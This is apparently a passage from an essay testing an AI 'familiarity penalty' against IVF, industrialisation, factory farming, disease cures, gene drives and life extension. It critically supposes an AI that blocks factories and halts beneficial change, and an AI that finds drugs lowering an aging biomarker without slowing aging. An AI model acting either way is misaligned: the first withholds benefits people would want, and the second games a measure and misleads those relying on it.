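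Researchers had already taken several small steps. They had transferred rabbit embryos in 1890, produced young from rabbit eggs fertilized in the laboratory in 1959, and fertilized human eggs in 1970. A penalty that shrank with each success would probably have required work on monkeys next. The Ethics Advisory Board recommended more such work, but it also judged human trials acceptable if researchers obtained informed consent from donors, kept no embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days, warned the public of any sign of extra risk to the children, and transferred embryos only within married couples.

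A requirement for permission can also become a ban if officials neglect to set up the body that grants it. From August 1975, the US health department could not fund IVF research until an ethics board had reviewed it, but the department did not appoint the board until September 1977, so it could not fund any for two years.

Lyne gives a rate of one IVF birth every 35 seconds, or about 900,000 a year. If five more years of animal research had delayed all later IVF births by five years, about four million fewer of these children would be alive. This rough estimate is probably too high, because later progress could have made up some of the lost time. But if IVF had caused serious defects, the same delay would have spared the first children from them. Nobody in 1978 could rule that out, so the good outcome does not show that the women who asked for more research were wrong.

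### Industrialization and its late rewards

British industrialization took much longer to benefit most of the people who lived through it. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, finds that between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage, meaning what pay could buy, by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. In Allen's model, new technology raised the demand for capital, so profits grew at the expense of wages. Owners invested part of those profits, and once investment had caught up with the technology, wages began to rise along with output.

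Economic historians dispute parts of this account. Crafts (2023), in *Slow real wage growth during the industrial revolution*, finds that labor's share of national income changed little and attributes slow wage growth to modest productivity growth. *Unreal wages?* uses payments to workers hired by the year and concludes that earlier estimates understate incomes during the period. The historian Charles Feinstein, who also allowed for unemployment, estimated that the living standards of an average working family improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s, according to Galofré-Vilà, Hinde and Guntupalli in *Heights across the last 2000 years in England*.

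Height roughly reflects childhood food and illness. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues measured thigh bones from 921 male skeletons and found that average height fell just before industrialization, reaching about its Roman level by the early nineteenth century. In *Optimists or pessimists?*, Cinnirella (2008) found that nutrition worsened from 1740 to 1865, except for a partial recovery among people born between 1805 and 1814.

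Many height records come from soldiers, however, and the World Economic Forum's *Did the industrial revolution make people shorter?* (2015) questions whether the decline was real. Armies relied on volunteers, so a fall in soldiers' heights may only reflect a change in who enlisted. Jaadla, Shaw-Taylor and Davenport (2020) agree that most of the early records have such biases. They also found an unbiased sample of men from Dorset in 1798–99, whose average height was very close to that of older recruits. This suggests that soldiers' heights were not badly misleading at that date, but a sample from one county at one date can't show how heights changed over time.

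The record on deaths is also mixed. *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Davenport, 2020) shows that life expectancy in England rose between about 1760 and 1820, despite the rapid growth of towns, partly because doctors learned to control smallpox. It then stalled until the 1870s. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney put life expectancy in large towns at 29 to 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s and blamed neglect in fast-growing industrial towns. Davenport answers that deaths among young children rose in the countryside too, at a time when scarlet fever had become more deadly. Szreter and Mooney's figure for large towns is still higher than the estimates of 18 to 22 years for London a century earlier.

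The gains from industrialisation came at different times. Life expectancy rose until about 1820, then did not rise again until the 1870s. On Allen's figures, wages began to keep up with output only around 1840, by which time someone who started work in 1780 had probably died.

People today have clear reasons to prefer the result. On Allen's figures, pay in 1900 bought two and a half times as much as in 1780. Young British men averaged 1.67 meters in the 1870s and 1.77 meters a century later, according to *Evolution pushes on as European men grow taller* (2013). People in 1780 already wanted enough food and children who survived, so this preference does not rest only on values that industry created. But the society that provided these things was new. By 1851 more than half the population of England and Wales lived in settlements of at least 2,500 people, and Davenport calls England the world's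 first truly urban nation.

A familiarity penalty is awkward to apply to Britain's industrialisation because no one decided to industrialise the country. Under the stepwise baseline, each new spinning mill would have been a small change compared with not building it, so thousands could have been approved without anyone judging the country they produced. A penalty measured from the Britain of 1780 would have grown every decade. By 1840 it would have been large, and the benefit to weigh against it would have been a 12% rise in workers' wages. Unless the AI predicted the next 60 years, it might have stopped industrialisation just before most of the benefit arrived.

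An AI that blocked factories to preserve the living conditions of Britain in 1780 would probably have failed to preserve them. Crafts and Mills estimate that the population could grow by 0.4% a year without pushing wages down before 1760, and by 1.5% afterwards. Population growth did become much faster, for reasons their model treats as coming from outside the economy. In their simulations, the same growth before industrialisation would have had a catastrophic effect on wages.

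A milder version of the penalty might have allowed factories while slowing the growth of towns until they had clean water and sewers. This could have saved lives. But Davenport argues that scarlet fever was also killing children in villages, and if so, slower growth would probably have saved fewer lives than Szreter and Mooney's account implies.

### Cheap meat

Intensive animal farming grew in steps that attracted far less attention. From the 1920s, farmers in rich countries learned to keep chickens indoors all year, with vitamins added to their feed. Antibiotics and faster-growing breeds followed, and pig farmers adopted similar methods. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, according to the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization, and about nine in ten of them are chickens.

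Opinion on factory farming depends on the question asked. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, 49% of American adults supported a ban on factory farming, although nearly all Americans eat meat. In binding votes, about 63% of California voters in 2018 backed minimum space for hens, pigs and calves, but about 63% of Swiss voters in 2022 rejected a plan to end intensive farming. Many people seem to dislike how farmers treat the animals without being willing to give up the system. How serious the wrong is depends on how much animals matter morally.

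A familiarity penalty would probably have allowed every step in the industrialisation of chicken farming. Each new shed or feed additive differed little from the year before, and people had always eaten chicken. A measure based on diets, prices and human health would have shown a modest improvement. Only a measure that included the lives of the animals would have shown an unprecedented change, and its designers would have had to think of including them. IVF caused much more unease at first, but now has far more support. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they show that the initial strangeness of a change can be a poor guide to how people judge it later.

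### Why later approval does not prove safety

IVF and factories may have shaped the people who now approve of them. This possibility weakens the argument that, since people came to approve of both after fearing them, they will come to approve of the next strange thing too.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach a person what she could not have learned in any other way and also change what she cares about. Paul's best-known example is a chance to become a vampire. All of a woman's friends have already done it and sincerely tell her it is wonderful, but they now have a vampire's tastes. She cannot know in advance what the life would be like for her, and their approval does not settle whether she should choose it, given what she values now. Paul thinks the decision to have a first child is similar. People who grew up with electric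 light and supermarkets are in somewhat the same position as the vampires when they compare their lives with those of 1780.

Critics reply that these choices are less hopeless than Paul suggests. Richard Pettigrew treats the woman's ignorance as ordinary uncertainty. He argues that she can use what she knows about herself and what others tell her to assign probabilities to how much she would like the new life, and then compare expected values. This leaves open whether her present or future tastes should count, and Pettigrew later proposed giving weight to both. Elizabeth Barnes argues that a woman who does not want children can reasonably refuse without knowing what motherhood feels like, even if motherhood would have made her glad of it.

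These replies are a reason to look for approval from people the change has not yet shaped. IVF had such approval, since the Americans who approved of it in an August 1978 poll had grown up without it and already knew what it was to want a child. The evidence for industrialisation is weaker because no comparable poll exists from 1780, though people then did want much of what it eventually brought.

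Elizabeth Harman has shown that even reasonable gladness about a past decision can mislead people about whether it was right. Suppose parents refuse a safe cure for their baby's deafness. Years later they love the child as he is, deafness included, and are glad they refused. Harman accepts that their gladness is reasonable but denies that it makes the refusal right. This applies especially to large historical changes. Without industrialisation, different couples would have met and had different children, so hardly anyone now alive would exist. People can be glad it happened for that reason alone, however much it harmed the workers of 1830.

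Those workers also can't be polled, and neither can the children who died in the towns or farm animals. If embryos have the moral standing that some of the witnesses in 1979 claimed for them, IVF also harmed some who can't be polled. Everyone in a present-day majority inherited the result, and most of them suffered none of the harm.

Finally, the usual examples are chosen selectively. People cite IVF in arguments about new technology because the fears about it now look exaggerated. They seldom mention lobotomy, an operation that cut connections in the brain to treat mental illness. Its inventor shared a Nobel Prize in 1949, and surgeons performed it on tens of thousands of patients before doctors largely abandoned it.

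Suppose 100 strange changes take place and 30 turn out well. People keep those 30 and still talk about them, but they remember only 10 of the 70 failures. Three-quarters of the changes they remember will then be successes, although the true rate was 30%. This distortion is worst for the outcomes that matter most to AI safety, because nobody would be left to remember a change that killed everyone.

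## Curing disease

The medical progress people hope for from AI resembles IVF, in that the methods may be strange but the patients would simply be well. The best-known list of such hopes is that of Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, who thinks powerful AI could bring the following within five to ten years:

| | Forecast | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving strains, and disease in places too poor to get the treatments |
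| Cancer | New cases and deaths both fall by 95% or more | Rare, difficult cancers |
| Genetic disease | Embryo screening prevents most of it, and better gene editing cures most people who already have it | Conditions that affect a large share of the body's cells |
| Alzheimer's | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Damage already done |

Amodei presents his forecasts for disease as guesses. For cancer, he starts from a death rate that has fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and infers that most cancer would disappear this century even without AI. But at that pace, 13% of today's death rate would remain after 100 years, and a 95% reduction would take nearly 150 years. His forecast therefore requires AI to achieve more than a century of progress at the current rate.

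### Health as a familiar end

Cures do well on the first three of the five questions. Nearly everyone has lived without cancer or Alzheimer's for decades, and many people die very old without getting either. People approve of recovery however it is described. People with different views of what is valuable also agree that recovery is good. A utilitarian, a religious believer and someone who cares most about freedom all want a sick child to get better. When believers refuse a treatment, such as a blood transfusion, they usually object to the method.

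Embryo screening is an exception on Amodei's list. It prevents disease, rather than curing it, by selecting which embryos will be born. It also faces the objection to discarding embryos, which has outlasted every other objection to IVF.

The last two questions, about what else changes and whether people can undo it, are harder to answer. Smallpox is the best test case because people have lived without the disease for more than 40 years. It killed about three in ten of the people who caught its common form, and some 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign against it. Health workers traced each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it, so the virus ran out of people to infect. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

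People who escaped smallpox already knew life without the disease, but a world without it was new. Hardly anyone regrets that change, so an outcome can be unprecedented for humanity and still have almost everyone's approval. After eradication, countries stopped routine vaccination, which left most people now alive with no immunity to smallpox and less protection against its relative mpox. The virus survives in two official laboratory stocks, in the United States and Russia, and governments have to plan for its possible use as a weapon. These side effects are small compared with the millions of deaths smallpox once caused each year.

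### One infant's gene therapy

KJ Muldoon was born with severe CPS1 deficiency. People with the condition lack a working liver enzyme that helps clear ammonia, which can then build up and damage the brain. About half of babies with the severe form die in infancy. According to NUCDF's *Baby KJ’s CRISPR treatment* (2025), KJ was the first person to receive a personalized CRISPR therapy, which doctors designed for his particular mutation.

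His doctors identified the mutation soon after his birth and within six months had made a base editor, a molecule that rewrites a single letter of DNA. They packed it into tiny droplets of fat that carry it to the liver, and gave him three doses between February and April 2025. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) announced the treatment that May. An ordinary trial was impossible because the drug fitted only one patient, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it under its rules for giving an experimental treatment to one seriously ill person.

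A year after the first dose, CHOP (2026) reported that he was walking and talking. He could eat more protein, needed less medication, and kept his ammonia under better control when he had a cold. He had no serious side effects. But Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas, one of the doctors who led the work, said the treatment "isn't a cure". With one child and no comparison group, nobody can tell exactly how much of the improvement came from the editing. The doctors are still watching for long-term effects.

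In February 2026 the FDA announced a route to approval for such therapies that treats all versions of one editor as a single drug. CHOP gives the example of a trial open to patients with any of seven related disorders, in which good results in as few as five to ten people could be enough. Researchers are also testing newer editors in conventional trials. *First patient receives prime editing therapy for Wilson's disease* (Delange, 2026) describes an experimental treatment for an inherited condition in which copper builds up in the body.

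The argument that cures require new methods but not unfamiliar outcomes fits KJ's case well. Nobody had received his drug before, but the result, a toddler who walks and talks, is familiar. Because the editing targeted his liver, it raises none of the worries about descendants that come with editing an embryo, but he could also still pass the mutation on.

### A drug that AI designed

Human researchers developed KJ's therapy. The most advanced test of a drug from generative AI, the kind that proposes new designs, is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how the company Insilico Medicine used one AI system to identify TNIK, a protein involved in scarring, as a target, and another to generate molecules to block it. The company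 went from target to drug candidate, now called rentosertib, in about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives three to five years as typical.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported the drug's first trial in patients. The trial randomly assigned 71 people in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common on the placebo as on the drug, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025). The researchers also measured how much air patients could forcibly breathe out, which rose by an average of 98.4 mL at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL on the placebo, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. A change of about 80 mL is large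 enough for patients to notice.

Each group had only about 18 people, so the difference of nearly 120 mL could be much smaller in a larger trial. Confirmation can require a trial like the one in *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026), which tested admilparant, another new drug for the same disease, in about 1,255 adults over 52 weeks. The lower dose met its goal, but the higher dose did not reach statistical significance. A trial of 71 people would have had little chance of revealing this odd pattern.

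In June 2025 Insilico's own scientists wrote in *AI Meets IPF* that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet passed all its clinical trials. Since then rentosertib has moved to phase III, the large trials that normally precede approval. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in September and called the trial the world's first phase III trial of a generative-AI drug. As of late 2026, AI has clearly shortened the search for candidates, but no large trial has yet shown that rentosertib works. Amodei expects trials to become faster too, because they are slow largely when a drug barely works.

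Like the imaginary cancer drug, rentosertib is a new way to pursue a familiar goal. If it works, patients will breathe more easily for longer.

### Malaria and the mosquito

Gene drives could end a disease by changing a wild species. A gene normally has a 50% chance of passing to each offspring, while a drive raises this above 90%, as GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026) explains. The drive carries instructions for an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap. If a share p of the gene copies in a population carry the drive, and a mosquito with one copy passes it on 95% of the time, the share in the next generation is

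p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.95

The gene drive starts at a frequency of one in a thousand and passes one half in the eleventh generation, assuming that mosquitoes mate at random and that carriers survive and breed as well as others. An ordinary gene would stay at about one in a thousand.

Researchers are working on two versions of gene drive against malaria. Target Malaria, an international research group, wants to reduce the population of the mosquito *Anopheles gambiae*, for instance by making it produce too few females. A Tanzanian project would leave the mosquitoes alive but unable to carry the parasite, according to allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026). With either version, people would live without malaria, as people in most rich countries already do. Only the Tanzanian version would leave the mosquitoes, and the animals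 that eat them, roughly as they are now.

The most advanced field work took place in Burkina Faso, where Target Malaria had worked since 2012 and first released modified mosquitoes in 2019. Target Malaria reported that two national agencies and an ethics committee approved another release in July 2025, and that the villages concerned agreed to it. On August 11 its researchers released about 16,000 males that father almost only sons (Kupferschmidt, 2025, *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*). These mosquitoes carried no gene drive, so the modification would have died out on its own. A week later the authorities sealed the laboratories. APAnews reports that the government then stopped the whole project and ordered the remaining samples destroyed. Officials also used insecticide against the males already released, and the decision disrupted related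 plans in Uganda (Nakkazi, 2025, *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research*).

Critics of a Gates-backed mosquito project in Burkina Faso cite ecological risk, ethical concerns and a lack of openness (The North Africa Post, *Burkina Faso grounds Gates-backed mosquito project amid sovereignty, ethics row*, 2025). Some also object to deliberately altering or eliminating any species, and want safer alternatives tried first. Pueyo (2026), in *Weapons of Mosquito Destruction*, argues that people could already eradicate malaria, along with a few species of mosquito, and should. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children, so if Pueyo is right about the technology, each year of delay means many preventable deaths.

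The alternatives are better than they appear in that argument. TechNet-21's *Burkina Faso records an exceptional 32% decline in malaria cases in 2025* credits the fall to nearly 15 million new bed nets, preventive drugs for four million people, and vaccines, among other measures. The gain may not last beyond one year, and a 32% fall is far from eradication. Still, familiar measures achieved a large reduction in the same country and year that the gene-drive project ended.

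The harder problem is getting evidence of how a gene drive would spread through a wild population. Releasing mosquitoes without a drive is a small, reversible step, but it can't provide that evidence. Only releasing a drive can, and a successful one may spread into countries that never agreed to it. So the health of the people saved isn't enough to make the end of malaria a familiar outcome. Smallpox eradication wiped out a virus, but nothing else depended on that virus.

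### Conditions that some people do not want cured

Gene drives target something everyone calls a disease, but people disagree about whether there is anything to cure in deafness or autism. Many deaf people regard themselves as a minority with its own languages and culture. In 1991 the US National Association of the Deaf condemned the approval of cochlear implants for children. By 2000 it accepted these electronic devices, which provide a sense of sound, as one option among several. The question has become more pressing now that the FDA has approved a gene therapy from Regeneron for hearing loss, as BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy* reports.

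An adult can decide for herself, but an infant can't, and waiting until he can is also a decision, because children learn spoken language best in their first few years. The child's later gladness wouldn't settle the question either, because a child who received a cure might be just as glad as the one in Harman's example, whose parents refused it. Each treated child would live an ordinary hearing life. But if nearly all parents chose treatment, sign languages would lose most of their future speakers, and those who remained deaf would have fewer schools and fewer people to talk to.

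People disagree about curing autism partly because the condition varies so much. Jim Sinclair, an autistic writer, told parents in 1993 that autism is a way of being that cannot be separated from the person, so wishing it away means wishing for a different child. Some parents of children who cannot speak and need care day and night feel that this argument has little to do with their lives, and want treatments. Amodei counts "low-functioning autism", but not autism in general, among the conditions that leave people with a very low quality of life, though many autistic people reject that label too.

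Epilepsy, poor sleep and self-injury are common among autistic people, and a cautious AI could treat these without curing autism itself. Sinclair's supporters and the parents could probably agree on such treatment, which is roughly what a penalty on disagreement between value models would favor. People who want autism itself cured would lose a cure they could otherwise have had.

### From cure to chosen bodies

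Amodei also predicts "biological freedom", meaning that people will fully control their weight, appearance, reproduction and other bodily processes. For the mind, he forecasts that drugs or other methods will help people who are easily angered or often drowsy, and that moments of joy or inspiration that are now rare will make up more of people's lives.

No clear line separates choosing one's body from medicine. Doctors already treat obesity, and contraception gave people control over a healthy process. But a cure ends at the health other people already have, while choosing a body has no natural stopping point. For example, a short man who grows to average height gains something he can observe in others. If everyone then wants to be taller than average, they can all pay for treatment and end up in the same order of height as before.

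Individually ordinary choices can also add up to a population nobody wanted. Having a son is a familiar outcome, but because many Chinese parents used ultrasound and abortion to avoid having daughters, the country had about 118 boys for every 100 girls by 2010, compared with a natural ratio of about 105. A penalty applied to each family separately would not have been triggered. Amodei concedes that screening embryos for complex traits will be controversial, and that parents might unknowingly select against good traits linked to the ones they avoid. Adults who change their own bodies, especially reversibly, raise far fewer difficulties.

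### Removing nearly all disease at once

Cures add up in the same way, and the size of the effect is surprising. In rich countries an adult's yearly risk of death doubles about every eight years. If cures multiply that risk by r at every age, people reach any given level of risk later by

delay = 8 × log₂(1/r) years

Cancer causes roughly a fifth of deaths in these countries. Preventing 95% of those deaths makes r 0.81, so it adds about 2.4 years to life expectancy, less than the current gap in life expectancy between many countries. If two groups of diseases each caused 45% of deaths, curing either group alone would add about 7 years. Curing both would add about 27, almost twice the sum of the separate gains, because people saved by one cure would no longer die soon afterwards from the other group. This simple model assumes that the remaining causes of death do not become more common in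 people who live longer, which may be impossible unless medicine also slows aging.

If lives lengthened from 80 years to 107, and the world continued to have about 130 million births a year, its population would eventually be about 3.5 billion larger than otherwise. Falling birth rates could offset much of this. Pensions would come under pressure sooner. In a stable population where everyone works from 20 to 65 and dies at 80, there are three workers for every retiree. If everyone died at 107 instead, there would be almost as many retirees as workers, and restoring the three-to-one ratio would mean working until about 85.

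Amodei expects the finances of Social Security and Medicare, the American pension and health programs, to improve radically as the ratio of working-age to retired people changes. Cures alone would worsen that ratio unless people retired later. His other reason, that economic growth from AI could pay for many more pensioners, is stronger. He has heard that even an extra 0.5% of productivity growth a year would transform the official projections.

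The effects on care depend on whether the added years are healthy. Without Alzheimer's, many families would no longer spend years looking after a parent. But if people survived cancer and heart disease but became very frail, they would need more care. Health care takes more than a sixth of American spending, and a healthy population would need far fewer doctors and nurses. Older workers could also stay in senior posts for decades longer, which would disadvantage younger workers.

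Each recovery would thus be familiar, but the country would have an age structure unlike any that people know. That seems a weak reason to withhold the cures, because governments can change a retirement age that turns out to be wrong but cannot bring back people who died waiting for a treatment.

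## Slowing or ending aging

Amodei also forecasts that people will live twice as long, to about 150. He says life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the twentieth century, so a second doubling would be "on trend" if AI compresses a century of research into a decade. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* reports that he argued at a World Economic Forum panel in Davos that if ordinary science would double the human lifespan in 100 years, AI might do it in five to ten.

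### The trend behind a lifespan of 150

Most of the twentieth-century gain in life expectancy came from preventing early deaths. *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* (Fries, Bruce and Chakravarty, 2011) reports that American life expectancy at birth rose from 49.2 years in 1900 to 77.9 in 2007, while remaining life expectancy rose over the twentieth century by only 6 years at age 65, 2.3 years at 85 and one year at 100. Our World in Data's *It's not just about child mortality, life expectancy increased at all ages* (2020) is right that older people gained too, but they gained far less. Americans who reach 65 now die at about 84 on average. If that average rose by 6 years a century, it would reach 150 in about 1,100 years.

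Fries and colleagues use the two trends to estimate a ceiling on average lifespan. The average age at death counted from birth is catching up with the average for people who have reached 65, but it can't exceed it, because the two would be equal if nobody died before 65. They would meet at 85.4 years if the trends from 1900 to 2007 continued, and at 89.8 if the trends since 1980 did. Fries and colleagues conclude that the highest average a population can attain is almost certainly below 100. But they assume that no "scientific elixir" changes the trends, and Amodei predicts one.

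Life expectancy gains are slowing even when measured by year of birth. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) covers 23 rich countries. In the leading countries, life expectancy rose by an average of 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born between 1939 and 2000, six forecasting methods give gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, a slowdown of 37% to 52%. At the earlier pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average, but under these forecasts no birth year through 2000 reaches that average. Some of the methods would have underestimated earlier gains, so the true slowdown may be smaller. In Switzerland, however, over half of the slowdown comes from smaller gains in survival to age 5, which are already on record. So few young children now die that preventing more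 of these deaths can add little to life expectancy.

Slower gains in life expectancy don't prove that people are near a biological limit. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) compares 450 regions of Western Europe. Men's life expectancy rose by about 100 days a year in the 1990s and by only 55 in 2018–19, but it kept rising at a fairly steady pace in the regions where people already lived longest. Between 1992 and 2019, the highest regional life expectancy rose by 82 days a year for men and 49 for women. A century at that pace would add about 22 years to men's lives and 13 to women's, well short of the 75 or so that Amodei's scenario requires.

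Cures alone could hardly raise life expectancy from 80 to 150. If an adult's risk of death doubles every eight years, they would have to prevent all but one in 430 deaths at every age. The alternative is to slow the doubling, so that after the age of 30 the risk grows about a third as fast as it does now. No past medicine has achieved this. Amodei accepts that it needs different methods from those that saved children, but he expects science to find some way to continue the long rise in life expectancy. His biological evidence is stronger than this trend. Some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and some turtles live for 200 years, so animals have no fixed limit near 100. A lifespan of 150 is therefore conceivable, but it would take a kind of breakthrough that the twentieth century did not produce.

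### Aging drugs in 2026

No candidate drug for slowing aging has yet extended life, or overall years of good health, in a randomized trial of healthy people, according to Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications*. Some people already take metformin, a diabetes drug, or rapamycin, a transplant drug, hoping to age more slowly. Regulators have approved neither for that purpose, as Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging expectations and science*.

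Testing is slow because someone who started treatment at 60 in 2030 would not turn 150 until 2120. Amodei concedes that researchers might double the lifespan within ten years and not yet know it. He therefore thinks the most important need may be "non-Goodhart-able" biomarkers, meaning measurements of aging that a drug cannot improve without slowing aging itself. According to Yu, Zeng and colleagues, as of 2025 doctors had no biomarker they could rely on to judge a treatment. An AI that searched for drugs to lower the reading on a biological clock might find ones that did so without slowing the patient's aging.

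### How long people say they want to live

Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* reports a telephone survey of 2,012 American adults, conducted in March and April 2013, about new treatments that could slow aging and extend the average life by decades, to 120 or more. The questions deliberately did not specify how healthy people would be at 120. Fifty-six percent of respondents said they would not want the treatments themselves, but 68% thought most other people would. Fifty-one percent thought the treatments would be bad for society, while 41% thought they would be good.

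Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, suspected that people were imagining decades of frailty. They asked 1,000 people online to choose between living to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. When people were guaranteed a youthful mind and body, 80% chose 120 or more, and 42% of the whole sample wanted to live indefinitely. When they were guaranteed only one of the two, 65% chose 85. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of guaranteeing health, because a sound mind in a failing body, or the reverse, is a worse prospect than an unspecified old age. In a second survey, of 1,500 people, the researchers compared guaranteed health with no guarantee, and the gap shrank to 17 percentage points.

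Respondents in more recent surveys were also promised good health but gave far more modest answers. A4LI, a group that campaigns for longevity research, published Public Policy Polling's *National Survey Results* (2025), which covers 755 registered American voters. Rosenthal and colleagues, most of them at universities in Singapore, surveyed 2,003 adults there in 2024.

| Survey | Health in the question | Answer |
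|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, US | Not specified | 38% want treatment to reach 120 |
| Donner and colleagues, second survey | Not guaranteed | 57% want 120 or more |
| Donner and colleagues, second survey | Guaranteed | 74% want 120 or more |
| Public Policy Polling, US | Good, for them and their loved ones | 17% want over 100 |
| Rosenthal and colleagues, Singapore | Optimal in body and mind, forever | About 8% want over 120 |

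Culture may explain part of the Singapore result, but not the gap between two American surveys in which respondents were promised health. The answer choices probably explain more. In the first survey by Donner and colleagues, a person who wanted to live to 95 had to pick 85 or 120. The voters could choose 80 to 90 or 90 to 100, and most picked one of those ranges. Armstrong's warning that people form values in response to a question applies especially well here, since 54% of Pew's respondents had never heard of the idea.

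Much of the reluctance to live longer is about decline. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 American adults that National Geographic commissioned. Sixty-four percent would accept a shorter life if it were free of physical and mental decline. Only 9% saw aging as a medical condition that science should try to treat, yet 61% would stop their own biological age at a particular year if they could. Stopping everyone's biological age would end aging, so support depends heavily on how the idea is described. Forty-one percent expected society to benefit if people lived past 150, and a quarter did not.

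The largest recent survey covered 12,078 adults in six European countries in April and May 2026. *Healthy aging and geroscience* (Piau and Vellas, 2026) reports that 84% wanted "aging well" to be a major national priority and 81% would have preventive check-ups. Clariane, a care company that employs Piau, paid for the survey. The results indicate support for a healthier old age, which is already familiar, but don't show how many Europeans want to live to 150.

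*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (Savulescu, 2025) reports a British survey in which Savulescu and his colleagues asked 198 people to choose between possible future worlds with different population sizes and lifespans. 69% preferred 2 million people living for 100 years to 64 million living for 75, although the larger population would have 24 times as many years of life. The preference for the smaller, longer-lived population began to reverse at about 150 years. Only 36% chose 2 million people living for 200 years over 8 million living for 150. Yet 52% chose the 2 million living for 200 years when the alternative was 64 million living for 100. With so few respondents, 52% is indistinguishable from an even split, and the turning point could easily be some decades away from 150 years.

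These respondents were judging a life that nobody has led, and people revise their views on age as they get older. Yu, Zeng and colleagues cite a study in which adults under 30 would choose, on average, to stop aging at 23, people aged 60 to 84 at 69, and people over 85 at 77. Someone aged 130 might well be content to be that age. The surveys are good evidence of people's present hopes and fears, which matter to anyone deciding whether to offer a treatment, but weak evidence of how such a life would go.

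*The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* argues that it is irrational to devote effort to creating ageless life, since nobody can tell whether it would be better or worse. This seems too strong. People can still judge the next ten healthy years, and they may reasonably want them. Not knowing what ageless life would be like is also no reason to refuse it, because refusal rests on a guess too.

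### Objections to a world without aging

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would become unbearable. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who took an elixir at 42 and has remained 42 for 300 years. She is bored and cold, and she refuses another dose. Williams thought that everything that could interest a person with her character had already happened to her. If her character changed enough for life to interest her again, it would be unclear why she should look forward to that future as her own. The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that many pleasures, such as music and friendship, stay enjoyable when repeated. Williams's argument also concerns centuries of life, so it is a weak objection to a lifespan of 150 years. Elina was also free to stop taking the elixir.

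Kass's objection applies sooner. He holds that people take life seriously because they know it is short, and that a generation that holds on to its place leaves too little room for its children. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* quotes his appeal to "resist the siren song of the conquest of aging and death". Nobody has seen what a doubled adult life does to ambition or to families. Far more people reach old age than in 1900, but old people do not live much longer than they did then. This weakens the common reply to Kass that life expectancy has already doubled without making people frivolous.

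Children would become rarer, and here the change can be calculated. People who did not age would still die of accidents and infections. Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026), in *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, took the death rate of Swiss 30-year-olds and supposed that it never rose. Half of such a population would survive another 1,759 years, which makes the average about 2,500. In a stable population, the number of births a year equals the population divided by life expectancy. For 10 billion people:

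| Life expectancy | Births a year | Share of people under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 125 million | About 23% |
| 150 | 67 million | 12% |
| 2,500 (no aging) | 4 million | Under 1% |

A world of 10 billion people with about as many births as the United States has today would be unlike any society on record, even if each healthy adult in it seemed ordinary. With more births, the population would keep growing. In countries where birth rates are already low, longer lives would at first only slow population decline.

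Death also removes people who will not step down. Franco and Mao held power until they died, and a ruler who did not age might hold it for centuries. The problem extends beyond dictators. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin found in 2019 that when an eminent life scientist died early, researchers who had never worked with that scientist began to publish more in the field. Universities and companies could limit how long anyone holds a post, but such limits would do less about wealth that compounds for 200 years and would not constrain a ruler who writes the rules.

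### The case for ending aging

The philosopher John Harris argues that saving a life and delaying a death are the same thing. A doctor who cures a 70-year-old's pneumonia gives her more years, and so would a drug that slowed her aging. If curing her is a duty, so is slowing her aging, whatever her age. Savulescu adds that if the world became overcrowded, Harris would rather limit births than lifespans. The argument is persuasive for a single patient but less convincing as a policy for everyone, because curing one woman's pneumonia does not affect how many children other people may have. Few people seem ready for such a limit. In the National Geographic survey, 20% would accept stricter limits on having children in exchange for lives beyond 120.

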